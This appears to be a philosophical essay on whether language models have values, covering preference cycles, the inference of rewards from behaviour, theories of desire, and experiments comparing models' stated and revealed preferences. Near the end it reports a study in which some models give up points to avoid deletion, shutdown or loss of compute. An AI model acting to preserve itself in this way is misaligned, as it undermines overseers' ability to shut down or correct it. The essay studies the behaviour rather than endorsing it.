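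Most philosophers find it hard to believe that "better than" can work like this, and some suspect that we can't imagine very long periods well enough to trust our judgements about them. But the example matters here even if Temkin and Rachels are wrong about what is better. Someone could think the series through, stand by each judgement and choose accordingly, and she would plainly care about how much pain there is and how long it lasts.

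Davidson would say that she subscribes to transitivity anyway. That is hard to accept if she has examined the principle and rejected it. Davidson calls the word "subscribe" misleading, because agents don't decide whether to accept the basic norms of rationality. If he means only that her choices must mostly conform to these norms, her choices can do so despite this cycle.

### Three fixed values and a cycle

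In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May described how a chooser with definite, unchanging standards could make choices that form a cycle. Suppose someone scores three possible replies to a worried friend for honesty, kindness and safety.

| Reply | Honesty | Kindness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

When she compares two replies, she picks the one that scores higher on at least two of the three values:

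- B beats A on kindness and safety.
- A beats C on honesty and kindness.
- C beats B on honesty and safety.

Her choices form a cycle, although her scores never change and there is no noise. The cycle arises in the same way as in Condorcet's paradox, with her three values in place of three voters.

May tested the idea by asking 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen made cyclic choices, about as many as coin flips would produce. But coin flips would produce cycles in both directions equally often, and all 17 students' cycles ran in the direction that the two-out-of-three rule predicts.

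A chooser who follows this rule responds sensibly to her values. If she discovered that C was more honest than she had thought and raised its honesty score to 4, C would beat A on honesty and safety and still beat B. It would become her favourite, and the cycle would disappear. Her choices are monotone, meaning that improving a reply in one respect, with everything else unchanged, never makes it lose a comparison it would have won. She would pass the value-ladder test of Ajayi and colleagues if each step raised one score without changing the others. The models failed about 40 per cent of the series in that test, so this rule alone can't explain their failures.

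Her cycle also differs from one that a mixture of rankings produces. When a chooser draws a ranking at random for each question, the mixture rule implies that

P(B over A) + P(A over C) + P(C over B) ≤ 2

because no single ranking can agree with all three choices. The probabilities in such a cycle can average at most two thirds. May's chooser is certain of each answer, so hers add up to 3. If a language model made all three choices in a cycle with 90 per cent probability, a mixture of rankings couldn't explain it, but a rule like May's could.

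Someone who follows the two-out-of-three rule still has values, even if the rule is a bad way to combine them. The rule ignores how large the differences between scores are, whereas someone who added up the scores would be indifferent between the three replies, since each totals 6. The person who follows the rule also weighs her values, because she sets two considerations against one, even though her choices don't rank the replies from worst to best. So the argument by Wasson and colleagues goes too far if it covers every kind of weighing. Their conclusion is safer when they limit it to moral competence that requires ranking the options.

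Someone who thinks coherent preferences are necessary for values can fairly point out that May's chooser is consistent about each value taken separately. When she ranks the replies by honesty alone, for example, the ranking is never circular. If her rankings were circular for all three values, it would be hard to say what she cared about. So some consistency seems necessary, but her final choices need not form a consistent ranking.

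### Which inconsistencies count against values?

A test that only counts preference cycles groups very different choosers together. It is more useful to ask what causes an inconsistency and what stays the same when the choices vary.

| Cause of the inconsistency | What stays the same | What it implies about values |
|---|---|---|
| Noise around one ranking | The ranking | Compatible with values, unless the noise overwhelms the differences between options |
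| Several stable rankings | Each ranking, and any preferences they share | Compatible with conflicting values, but only the shared preferences clearly belong to the whole system |
| Sensitivity to morally relevant context | The concern behind the choices | Compatible with values, which often require it |
| Sensitivity to the order or wording of the options | Possibly nothing about the outcomes | Undermines the attribution wherever order or wording decides the choice |

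We still attribute preferences to a tired person who sometimes picks what she likes less. But the amount of such noise matters. In Thurstone's model, with a variance of 1 for each option, an option that scores a tenth of a point higher wins 53 per cent of the time, so a preference that weak hardly guides choice. In the experiment by Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o chose its favoured outcome in about 90 per cent of its answers, so noise isn't a serious problem for attributing values to it.

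People can be torn between commitments, and a group can contain members who disagree. Chawla and colleagues also applied their mixture analysis to people's answers to the Moral Machine's runaway-car dilemmas and found three rankings. The largest, with 59 per cent of the weight, places saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals. Another, with 26 per cent, places saving doctors and executives above saving children and pregnant women. The third, with 15 per cent, bears no clear relation to the first.

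Both of the larger rankings make sense as values, even to someone who disagrees with them. Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking, which has a correlation of 0.68 with the one that protects the vulnerable. The older Gemma 3 12B has about two rankings, and they are harder to interpret. One of them protects pregnant women but sacrifices children in strollers. On Davidson's view, we attribute an attitude partly because it makes sense alongside others, and it is hard to think of a concern that would favour pregnant women and disfavour small children. Even if this ranking is stable, it may be closer to DeepSeek-R1's confusion about the size of Denver than to a value.

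Whether a model has values also depends on when it uses each ranking. If it follows one ranking in medical conversations and another in legal ones, each might be a value that belongs to a role. If it draws a new ranking at random for every question, the only lasting attitudes that guide its choices across situations are the preferences that all the rankings share. For example, if they all place clean water above a late train, the model prefers clean water every time.

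In Wasson and colleagues' tests, sanctity ranked at the top for some models and at the bottom for others, depending partly on the acts involved. They say it may be reasonable for a model's priorities to change with the moral content, and they leave ethicists to decide whether these changes are desirable. The acts in each block also differed in severity by up to about one point on a five-point scale, so a change in rank may only show that one example was worse.

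Some priorities were fairly stable. Physical care came first or second in 78 per cent of the sets that fitted a ranking. But in every block, human raters had judged violations of physical care more severe than violations of loyalty, so the result could reflect a concern for severity rather than for physical care as such.

One can explain away any inconsistency in a model's choices by pointing to a difference in context, since no two questions are exactly alike. That explanation supports attributing a value to the model only if the difference is something an agent could care about and also predicts the model's answers to new questions.

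**Order and wording.** An option's position on the page is not normally a reason to prefer it. In the fourth block, Grok ranked the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven. When the researchers swapped the options, it fell to sixth, and 18 of the 21 pairs came out in the opposite order. Human moral judgements also change with the order of the cases, and Wasson and colleagues say it is unsettled whether the effect is larger in language models. So a position effect can't rule out values by itself. We need to know how strong it is compared with the effect of the content.

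A simple model separates the two. Let d be how strongly the content favours x over y, and b how strongly the model favours whatever comes first:

- When x comes first, the logarithm of the odds of choosing x is d + b.
- When x comes second, it is d − b.

The choice stays the same after a swap only if d is larger than b, ignoring their signs. With d = 0.5 and b = 2, the model favors x by about 12 to 1 when x comes first, and y by about 4.5 to 1 when x comes second. Averaging the two results shows a slight preference for x, even though the model favors whichever option comes first.

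By this standard, the evidence varies greatly between models and between sets of questions. In Gemini's fifth block, the only preference that held in both orders was that the violation of emotional care was worse than the violation of liberty, which is almost no basis for attributing moral priorities to the model. GPT-5.2 gave the same results in both orders for three of its six blocks, so the case that content guided those choices is stronger.

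The effects of wording are harder to classify, because rewording a question can change its meaning. If the answers change when a prompt adds that choosing one outcome prevents the other, the model may be responding to new information, but if a typing error changes them, the model isn't responding to anything that matters about the outcomes.

### Reading values through mistakes

Sorting inconsistencies in this way requires an observer to decide which choices express a preference and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't settle this. They describe an agent by two things: a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's biases and errors.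 If π is the agent's policy, meaning what it does in each situation, then

p(R) = π

The observer sees the behaviour π and wants to know the reward function R. But for any π and R, some planner turns R into π, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

Suppose a model always picks the library over the parrot. These three explanations fit its behaviour perfectly:

- It values the library more and picks what it values more.
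- It values the parrot more and picks what it values less.
- It values neither, and its planner produces this answer whatever the reward function.

Further observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't single out one planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. The planner that ignores rewards is hardly longer than that, so it is one of the simplest explanations. Changing the sign of both the planner and the reward function turns an explanation into its opposite and adds very little to its length.

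Part of this argument is informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that their result holds for reasonable languages, and "reasonable" has no settled definition.

The result also limits what we can learn from a short ranking that predicts a model's choices. We could rank water first, then library, parrot and train, and assume the model picks what it likes best. Reversing the ranking and assuming the model picks what it likes least would predict the same answers, and the two descriptions are almost equally short. The predictions show that the model's answers follow an order, but not which end of it the model favours, or whether it favours either.

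Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which can't come from observing behaviour alone. People constantly make such assumptions about one another, and they often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that they share the same assumptions. Davidson recommends starting with one, that the person we want to understand is much like ourselves. This works well for other people, who have similar bodies and needs. It is less reliable for a language model, which can produce human-sounding answers without the needs that lead people to give them.

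Researchers who study how to infer rewards often assume that an agent makes random mistakes but usually chooses what it values more. This assumption handles noise well but fails when the mistakes are systematic, because an error that an agent repeats often enough looks like a preference. Position bias, if it is a mistake, is a systematic one. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model that always answers "A" as indifferent, while Wang and colleagues treat position as a bias to remove before measuring the strength of a preference. Both approaches are reasonable, but each depends on an assumption about how the model turns preferences into answers.

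If any values can fit any behaviour, then cyclic choices can't prove that a model has no values or show which values it has. Someone who says that a model cares about honesty despite its inconsistent answers needs to explain why that concern fails to guide some of them, and to support the explanation with evidence beyond the answers themselves.

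## What do theories of desire and valuing require besides consistent choice?

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, so they also disagree about what evidence, besides a language model's answers, would count towards its having one. A model could be more consistent than any that researchers have tested, ranking clean water for a town above a library, a library above a parrot and a parrot above a late train, whatever the wording, the order of the options or the conversation. Some theories of desire imply that this model may well want the town to have clean water, while others imply that its answers hardly bear on whether it does.

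### Desires as part of the best explanation

Interpretationists think a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour, however it works inside. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett both defended versions of this view. Dennett wrote that a system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

A loose version of the view might attribute beliefs and desires to a thermometer, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing*. Dennett avoids this by requiring that treating the system as an agent explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. His condition also excludes the program that sorts outcomes alphabetically, because anyone who knows the sorting rule can predict every choice without supposing that the program "wants" early titles. Language models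 are different because we can seldom predict a model's answer from knowing that it is a network trained to predict text, but we can from knowing how it ranks the outcomes.

But the model might only be reporting what most people would prefer. A belief about public opinion and a desire to report it would also explain its answers. To decide between the two explanations, an interpretationist would look at everything else the model does. Suppose it put clean water first in every forced choice but, when asked to draw up the town's budget, spent nothing on pipes. The best explanation of its behaviour as a whole probably wouldn't include a desire for clean water. So consistent answers are not sufficient on this view. Mostly coherent behaviour is necessary, for the reason Davidson gave, but an isolated cycle in the model's preferences doesn't prevent us from attributing desires to it.

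Many combinations of beliefs and desires fit the same behaviour, and David Lewis held that the right one must also be reasonable for someone with that agent's history. This bears on Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because it gives a reason to reject the idea that our model loves late trains and always picks what it likes least. The constraint is a weaker guide for a language model than for a person, because a model doesn't drink water or borrow books and it is unclear what would be reasonable for it to want.

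Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied interpretationism to ChatGPT. According to Berger and Dung's *Mask or Mind?* (2026), they attribute beliefs and desires to a language model if the theory that does so best combines accuracy, precision and tractability. "It wants good things to happen" is easy to use but imprecise, since we can't use it to predict whether the model will pick the library or the parrot. A full description of the network is accurate and precise, but nobody could use it to make predictions by hand. A short ranking of outcomes does well on all three criteria, at least for questions about those outcomes.

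In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein compares desires with tectonic plates. Goldstein argues that plates exist because they belong to the best theory of geology, and that desires likewise exist if they belong to the best theory of behaviour, even if nothing inside the system represents what is desired. The blog's author, who had called such states merely "as if" mental states, replied that geologists infer plates as causes of what they observe. This is a fair challenge, because if a desire is meant to be as real as a plate, we would expect it to help cause behaviour, and then what happens inside the model matters.

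Goldstein and Lederman also treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Mazeika and colleagues asked every question in their utility experiments separately, so on this view each answer would come from a different agent. As with the fruit flies, no single agent made enough choices to form a cycle or avoid one. But the evidence is better for language models, because every conversation starts from the same weights. One agent's answer is therefore good evidence of what another would have said to the same question, and interpretationists care about what a system would do as well as what it does.

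Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers as saying that language models plausibly have beliefs and desires if interpretationism is correct. Berger and Dung explain that Chalmers also has a more cautious term, "quasi-desire", for a state that meets the interpretationist's definition, whether or not it is a real desire. Much of what the utility experiments support could be stated in terms of quasi-preferences. Saying that a model has quasi-preferences is a claim about prediction, so someone who thinks that real desires need more can agree with it.

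### Dispositions to act

According to Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call this narrow dispositionalism, because the dispositions don't include any conscious experience. Timothy Schroeder, who rejects this view, calls it the standard theory of desire because it is so widely held.

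Forced choices seem to be poor evidence of desire under Stalnaker's definition. Answering "A" does not bring clean water to anyone, and a model with true beliefs about its situation wouldn't expect it to. The model could therefore answer consistently without being disposed to bring clean water about. The choices Wang and colleagues studied are better evidence, because a model that picked a task then had to start doing it.

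Coherence matters less on this account than one might expect, because the definition applies to one desire at a time. A chooser whose preferences cycle among water, library and parrot might still work to bring about any one of them when the alternative is nothing. But some combination of beliefs and desires must still make sense of its actions.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the theory to language agents, programs built around a language model. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each resident has a file in plain English that begins with a backstory and some goals. The program adds the resident's observations to the file, then prompts the language model to draw general conclusions from the important ones and to plan the resident's day. One resident had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every other resident,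 asked them what they would like to do there, and added their suggestions to its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this resident wanted the party to happen. They say little else would unify its many conversations or explain why the party happened. They conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires according to every viable version of narrow dispositionalism or interpretationism.

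Even if they are right, the desire belongs to the agent rather than to the language model underneath it. On their account, the best candidate for the desire is a sentence that a programmer put in the file, saying that the resident desires the party. If the programmer had written "funeral" instead, the same language model would have planned a funeral. So the argument doesn't show that the model has the preferences it expresses in forced choices. An agent's desire could even conflict with the ranking its underlying model gives when nobody has assigned the model a goal.

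Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious about language models and the chatbots built from them. They find suggestive evidence of planning in economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. Mei and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to make more generous proposals after playing the other role. Coding agents provide stronger evidence, since they break a large task into parts, write and test the code, and change their plans when something fails.

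Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons to hesitate before attributing desires to a language agent. Its goal comes from the user, it starts each session without memories of earlier ones, and its training may have produced only a patchwork of habits that depend on the prompt. The first reason seems weak, because an employee can come to want what her employer asked for. The second counts more against lasting values than against desires, since someone with severe amnesia can want a cup of tea. The third is more serious, because a disposition that disappears when someone rephrases the request is hardly a disposition to bring anything about.

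They consider this kind of instability perhaps the biggest threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and suggest two replies. One is that each conversation is a separate agent, as Goldstein and Lederman think. The other is that the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things in different conversations to achieve it. On the second reply, the model would have a desire, but the ranking wouldn't show what it cares about, just as the civil servant carries out the public's wishes without caring about libraries.

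### Acting without seeing the point

Some philosophers think that even a stable disposition to act is not enough for desire. Warren Quinn imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he sees turned off, though he has no interest in hearing anything. His choices would be consistent, since he would always choose "on" over "off". Yet it sounds wrong to say that he wants the radios on in the way a music lover does.

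On T. M. Scanlon's account, when someone desires something, her attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to count in favour of it. Someone who wants the library to reopen notices the scaffolding coming down and thinks about the books she will borrow. A forced choice can't reveal whether a model's attention works this way, because the question itself directs the model's attention to both outcomes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that the residents of Smallville consult their goals when deciding whether to attend to something new, so an artificial system could meet a condition like Scanlon's.

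Chris Heathwood draws a related distinction between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that, for language agents, genuine attraction might require the disposition to come from reasoning towards the agent's basic goals, which would rule out habits and addictions. But an agent doesn't adopt its most basic goals by reasoning towards some further goal, so the suggestion can't explain what makes those goals attractive, and turning on radios could be one of them.

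### A state that represents what the system wants

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske think a desire is an internal state that represents its object and helps to cause behaviour. Fodor set three conditions for a psychology of beliefs and desires. These states must be about something, so that beliefs can be true or false and desires can be satisfied or unsatisfied. They must also have effects, and the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. One such generalisation is that someone who wants a drink and believes there is water in the kitchen will tend to go there.

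Here Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence is strong, at least for representation. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A probe trained on its activations classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. To find out whether the model also uses this information, researchers can edit the activations to indicate a different board and see whether the model's next move changes to match. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models also meet this causal condition.

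Applying the same approach to desires is harder. Researchers can check a probe for an Othello board against the known positions of the pieces. Mazeika and colleagues could check their utility probe only against the model's own choices, so the probe can't distinguish a model that cares about outcomes from one that predicts how people would rate them.

A representationalist would say that the two models differ in what the score does. If a model wants clean water, the score should combine with the model's beliefs to produce whatever action would get the water. The score should only help the model answer questions about popularity if the model merely believes that clean water is popular.

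*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four conditions for an internal representation to count as a belief. It should be accurate, cohere with other representations, appear across different domains, and typically help to produce the system's output. Accuracy has no obvious counterpart for desires, which aren't true or false, but the other conditions carry over. A representationalist account of desire therefore also includes coherence, in the loose sense that the states mostly fit together. Forced choices test coherence directly, but they give little evidence of whether the same state is at work when the model writes a budget or advises a user.

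Dretske's account of desire also depends on a system's history. Roughly, an internal state is a desire for something if it makes getting that thing reinforce the behaviour that led to it. A rat's hunger is a desire for food because food makes a hungry rat more likely to repeat what it has just done. When a language model answers "A" to choose an outcome in which a town gets clean water, the answer doesn't bring that outcome about, so the outcome can't reinforce the answer. High ratings did reinforce the model's answers in the later stages of training, so on Dretske's account they are a better candidate for what the model wants. Even that is doubtful once training stops, because nothing reinforces its answers any more.

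Instability is a problem for representationalists too. Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that an internal state could count as a belief or a desire if it guides behaviour under one prompt but not under another. They still expect the issue to be easier to settle on representationalism than on interpretationism, because researchers can inspect every number inside a language model, while the behavioural evidence is much more limited than it is for people.

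### Desires that need feeling

On the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. Someone who wants the library to reopen would be pleased to read that it had. If language models can't feel anything, then on this theory they have no desires, however consistently they rank outcomes. If they can, we would still have to find out separately whether the outcomes they rank highest please them, because a ranking gives only an order.

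Eric Schwitzgebel has a milder view about belief. He thinks that believing something involves dispositions to behave, to think and to have certain experiences, and that a being with only some of these dispositions is a borderline case. If we extended his view to desire, a model that acted and reasoned as if it wanted clean water but felt nothing would be a borderline case of wanting it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that feeling seems unnecessary for desire. They think we can conceive of someone who does her duty because she wants to do what is right, but takes no pleasure in it. And if intelligent aliens arrived, we could plausibly learn what they wanted before we knew whether they were conscious. These examples are some evidence against the hedonic theory, but a defender could reply that the dutiful person would at least feel relief at having done the right thing, and that in attributing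 desires to the aliens we would be assuming they had feelings.

Some philosophers explain pleasure in terms of desire, so that an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants to be having it. On this view, it might be easier for a machine to have pleasures. But the view can't be combined with the hedonic theory, which explains desire in terms of pleasure, because the two explanations would be circular.

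### Wanting something without valuing it

A person can want something badly without valuing it. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt described an addict who hates his addiction. He wants the drug, but he also wants this desire not to move him to act. If he always gives in to the craving, he takes the drug as consistently as an addict who is happy with his addiction. An observer who recorded only whether each man took the drug would get the same ranking for both. The two men differ in their second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires.

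Frankfurt used this distinction to explain what makes someone a person, and Lewis later proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. On Lewis's proposal, a chooser with a perfectly consistent ranking of water, library, parrot and train could have desires but no values, if it had no attitude toward its own desires.

A ranking could reveal second-order desires if the list included outcomes such as "you stop craving the drug" or, for a language model, "later versions of you care less about honesty". But even people's rankings of such outcomes need careful interpretation. Frankfurt pointed out that a doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug, to understand his patients, without wanting to act on the craving. A model might rank the change in honesty last because it wants to go on caring about honesty, or because it has learned that people want AI systems to be honest.

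Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, and asked why it should represent what the person really wants any more than the others do. On his view, to value something is to judge it good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet without valuing it, because he sees nothing good in doing it.

Of these accounts, Watson's fits the utility experiments best. He thought that an agent must rank alternatives by their worth, so coherence matters, although he didn't require a complete ranking without cycles. An answer to "Which would you prefer?" could directly express a judgement of worth. But Watson also thought that what a person values must have some influence on what moves her. A language model's judgements of worth might have no influence on what it does when its choice affects the outcome, whereas the squash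 player's urge can move him without any judgement behind it. The model would also have to make the judgement itself, unlike the historian who knows what the Romans thought would please Jupiter.

Samuel Scheffler asks for more. He argues that valuing something involves a set of dispositions:

- to believe that it is valuable;
- to feel various emotions about it, depending on what happens to it;
- to regard those emotions as appropriate;
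- to treat facts about it as reasons for acting.

Someone who values the local library thinks it is a good thing, feels anxious when the council discusses closing it, and doesn't consider her anxiety silly. If there is a public meeting about the closure, she sees a reason to go. Many people who never visit the library also believe it is valuable, and would rank keeping it open above some other outcomes, but they don't value it as she does.

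A ranking might provide evidence of the belief and some evidence of what the chooser treats as a reason. It can't show whether the chooser has an emotion or thinks it appropriate. Whether a language model could have the emotions depends partly on what an emotion is. If emotions have to be felt, the model must be conscious to have them, but if they are patterns of changes in attention, expression and action, an unconscious system might have them. Scheffler's account doesn't require a coherent ranking in either case. For example, someone can value two friendships deeply without knowing which she would give up first.

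The table gives the verdicts when "coherent" means complete and transitive.

| Theory | Is coherence necessary? | Is it sufficient? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism (Davidson, Dennett, Lewis) | No, but behaviour must mostly make sense | No | The desire must belong to the best explanation of everything the system does |
| Narrow dispositionalism (Stalnaker) | No | No, if the answers have no effects; nearly, if the chooser acts to bring about what it ranks higher | A disposition to bring the outcome about, given the system's beliefs |
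| Desire as directed attention (Scanlon) | No | No | Attention that keeps returning to what favours the outcome |
| Representationalism (Fodor, Dretske) | No, but the internal states must mostly fit together | No | An internal state that represents the outcome and helps to cause action towards it |
| Hedonic theory of desire | No | No | A disposition to feel pleasure |
| Valuing as a second-order desire (Lewis, building on Frankfurt) | No | No | A desire to have the desire |
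| Valuing as judging good (Watson) | Partly, since the agent must rank alternatives by worth | No | The agent's own judgement, with some power to move it |
| Valuing as a set of dispositions (Scheffler) | No | No | Belief, emotions that seem appropriate, and treating facts about the thing as reasons |

### Can we skip the theories?

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue directly from what language models do. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise the argument, models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. We already accept reasoning like this about people. When a waiter recommends the soup, we conclude that he has some beliefs about it without first consulting a theory of desire.

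A sceptic can agree that answering a question requires a mind, and argue that language models don't answer questions because they lack the necessary mental states. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have literal meanings only if the model has certain kinds of intention, which language models can't plausibly have. If they are right, a model that writes "I recommend the soup" hasn't recommended anything, so Cappelen and Dever can't use the claim that it has as a premise.

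Each side assumes what the other denies, and the utility experiments don't help, because a model's "A" is one more output whose meaning is in dispute. Some philosophers and linguists take a position between the two. They think a model's words can have meanings without any intentions behind them, because the model takes part in a community of speakers whose words already mean something. On this view, a model's "I recommend the soup" is a meaningful English sentence, but producing it doesn't prove that the model has a mind.

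A model could still have preferences even if its outputs were meaningless. A worm says nothing when it turns its head towards better food, but the turn still shows which food it tends to choose. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that a forced-choice answer states what the model prefers. It gives a weaker reason to doubt preferences inferred from choices that bring something about, since those choices could reveal a preference even if the letter "A" meant nothing.

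## Which tests could distinguish values from merely consistent answers?

A model that wants a town to have clean water and a model that only predicts what people favour can give the same answer to every forced choice, but we would expect them to differ in other ways. The model that wants clean water should give something up for it, act on an internal state that represents it, and pursue it in long tasks. Its account of its priorities should mostly match its behaviour, and it should sometimes keep those priorities when it thinks most people disagree. Researchers can test each of these expectations and have begun to do so.

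### Does the model do what it says?

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions about principles and paired each with specific situations in which the principle favours one of two options. They put each general question to a model in ten wordings to estimate how often it endorses the principle, then counted how often it follows the principle in the situations. The deviation is

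D = | P(follows the principle in context) − P(endorses the principle) |

A model that endorses a principle in eight wordings out of ten but follows it in four situations out of ten has a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of this is chance, because the deviation can't be negative and so random differences don't cancel out in the average. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would have an average deviation of about 0.18 with ten answers of each kind.

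Some of the questions also don't test the model's own values. One is whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. In the matching situation, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000, and must say whether he likes Veronica, who earns more, or Flora, who is better looking. The first answer is a belief about people and the second is a character's choice, so a mismatch is little evidence of what the model cares about. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, objects to the role-play and to counting it as gender bias when a model has to choose "she" or "he" for a nurse. Wang and colleagues point out that the situations are hypothetical, so the study compares two kinds of statement.

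The size of the gap also depends on which answers the researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They asked the models to compare the values in the abstract, then to choose between actions in 3,000 written dilemmas, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. When the models had to pick a side in both parts, the correlation varied widely. When they could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, it rose markedly, from about 0.2 to 0.7 for the largest Llama 3.1. When they could give these answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

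Mahajan and colleagues discard neutral answers before they rank the values. In the abstract questions, where models were neutral between 48 and 100 per cent of the time, this removes weak preferences and leaves strong ones, which carry over better to the dilemmas. But some models were also neutral in nearly every dilemma, which left too few choices for a reliable ranking. The correlation of 0.7 is therefore evidence only about a model's firmest preferences. "Depends" may also be the right answer for a system whose values leave gaps in its preferences.

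The researchers then put each model's stated ranking into its standing instructions. This should have brought the models' choices closer to their rankings, but only a few models improved, and the Claude models consistently got worse. The instruction may have been too long to follow. Mahajan and colleagues note that in earlier work by Liu and colleagues, the same technique helped much more with three values than with six.

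Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used medical cases, and measured beliefs separately from choices. They asked a model how likely a patient was to have a disease and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. If p is the model's probability of disease, its expected losses are

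- diagnose: (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm
- rule out: p × the cost of a missed disease
- defer: the cost of deferring.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a false diagnosis, 4 for a missed one and 0.5 for deferring, and let p be the probability that the condition is present. At p = 0.3 the expected losses are 0.7 for diagnosing, 1.2 for ruling the condition out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. At p = 0.6 they are 0.4, 2.4 and 0.5, so it should diagnose. The researchers found the losses that best fitted each model's decisions, and also asked the model what losses it would use.

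| Model | Decisions that match the costs it reports | Decisions that match the fitted costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

With three options, random choices would match about a third of the time, so the costs that GPT-5 reported with minimal reasoning predicted its decisions worse than chance. The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit those decisions. Some models also deferred in almost every case, which a very low cost of deferring easily explains. When the researchers added a probability to the prompt, the fitted costs changed substantially. So even a set of costs that describes a model's decisions well may reflect the prompt rather than a lasting attitude.

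A mismatch between a model's stated values and its choices doesn't rule out values, since people also misdescribe their motives. But it shows that we can't use the model's own account to find out what it values. A match would be reassuring but not decisive, because a model playing an honest character will both praise honesty and choose it in written dilemmas.

### What will the model give up?

A model can say that clean water matters without giving anything up. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tried to introduce a trade-off with a game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and is instructed to get as many as it can. In five versions, picking 3 also has a bad consequence for the model, such as deletion, shutdown or a loss of computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In a sixth, picking 2 earns the model free time. The researchers ran each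 severity 50 times with eight models, for a total of 48 combinations of model and consequence.

Claude Opus 4.1 took the three points when the deletion rating was 0 and gave them up at every higher rating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took them at ratings up to 4 and gave them up from 5 onwards. But only 5 of the 48 combinations met the researchers' standard for a coherent trade-off, and 26 showed no trade-off.

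The figure of five is probably an underestimate because the standard is strict. A pattern counts as coherent only if it never reverses, even slightly, and with 11 severity levels a small reversal will often occur by chance. GPT-4o's choices about deletion changed completely across the scale, but the researchers classed this as a weak trade-off because the pattern was unstable.

It is less clear that the models gave anything up. The points can't be exchanged for anything, and the only reason to want them is the instruction to collect them. A model that ignores the threat of deletion may just be following that instruction. One that heeds the threat may be answering as an AI in a story would, or avoiding deletion so that it can earn points in later rounds. To test for this strategy, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that the round was the final one, and they report that the results didn't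 fit a purely strategic explanation.

A more realistic test is whether a model puts more effort into achieving outcomes it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first fitted utilities to the forced choices of seven models, using the method of Mazeika and colleagues. The utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices on average. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to enter a competition by writing essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving people of a particular nationality. Three language models judged the entries without seeing the prize.

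Entries written for a preferred prize won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6, so any effect was small. The win rate didn't rise when the difference in utility was larger, or when the models could reason before writing essays. The models were able to write better entries, since those written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with entries written without one.

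The appeal for effort improved the entries, which counts against the objection that a conscientious writer does her best whichever charity benefits. A better objection is that the models may not have believed the sponsor was real. Someone who wants clean water won't try harder for a prize she thinks is imaginary. But the models didn't ignore the prize altogether, because when it would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries that had no prize attached.

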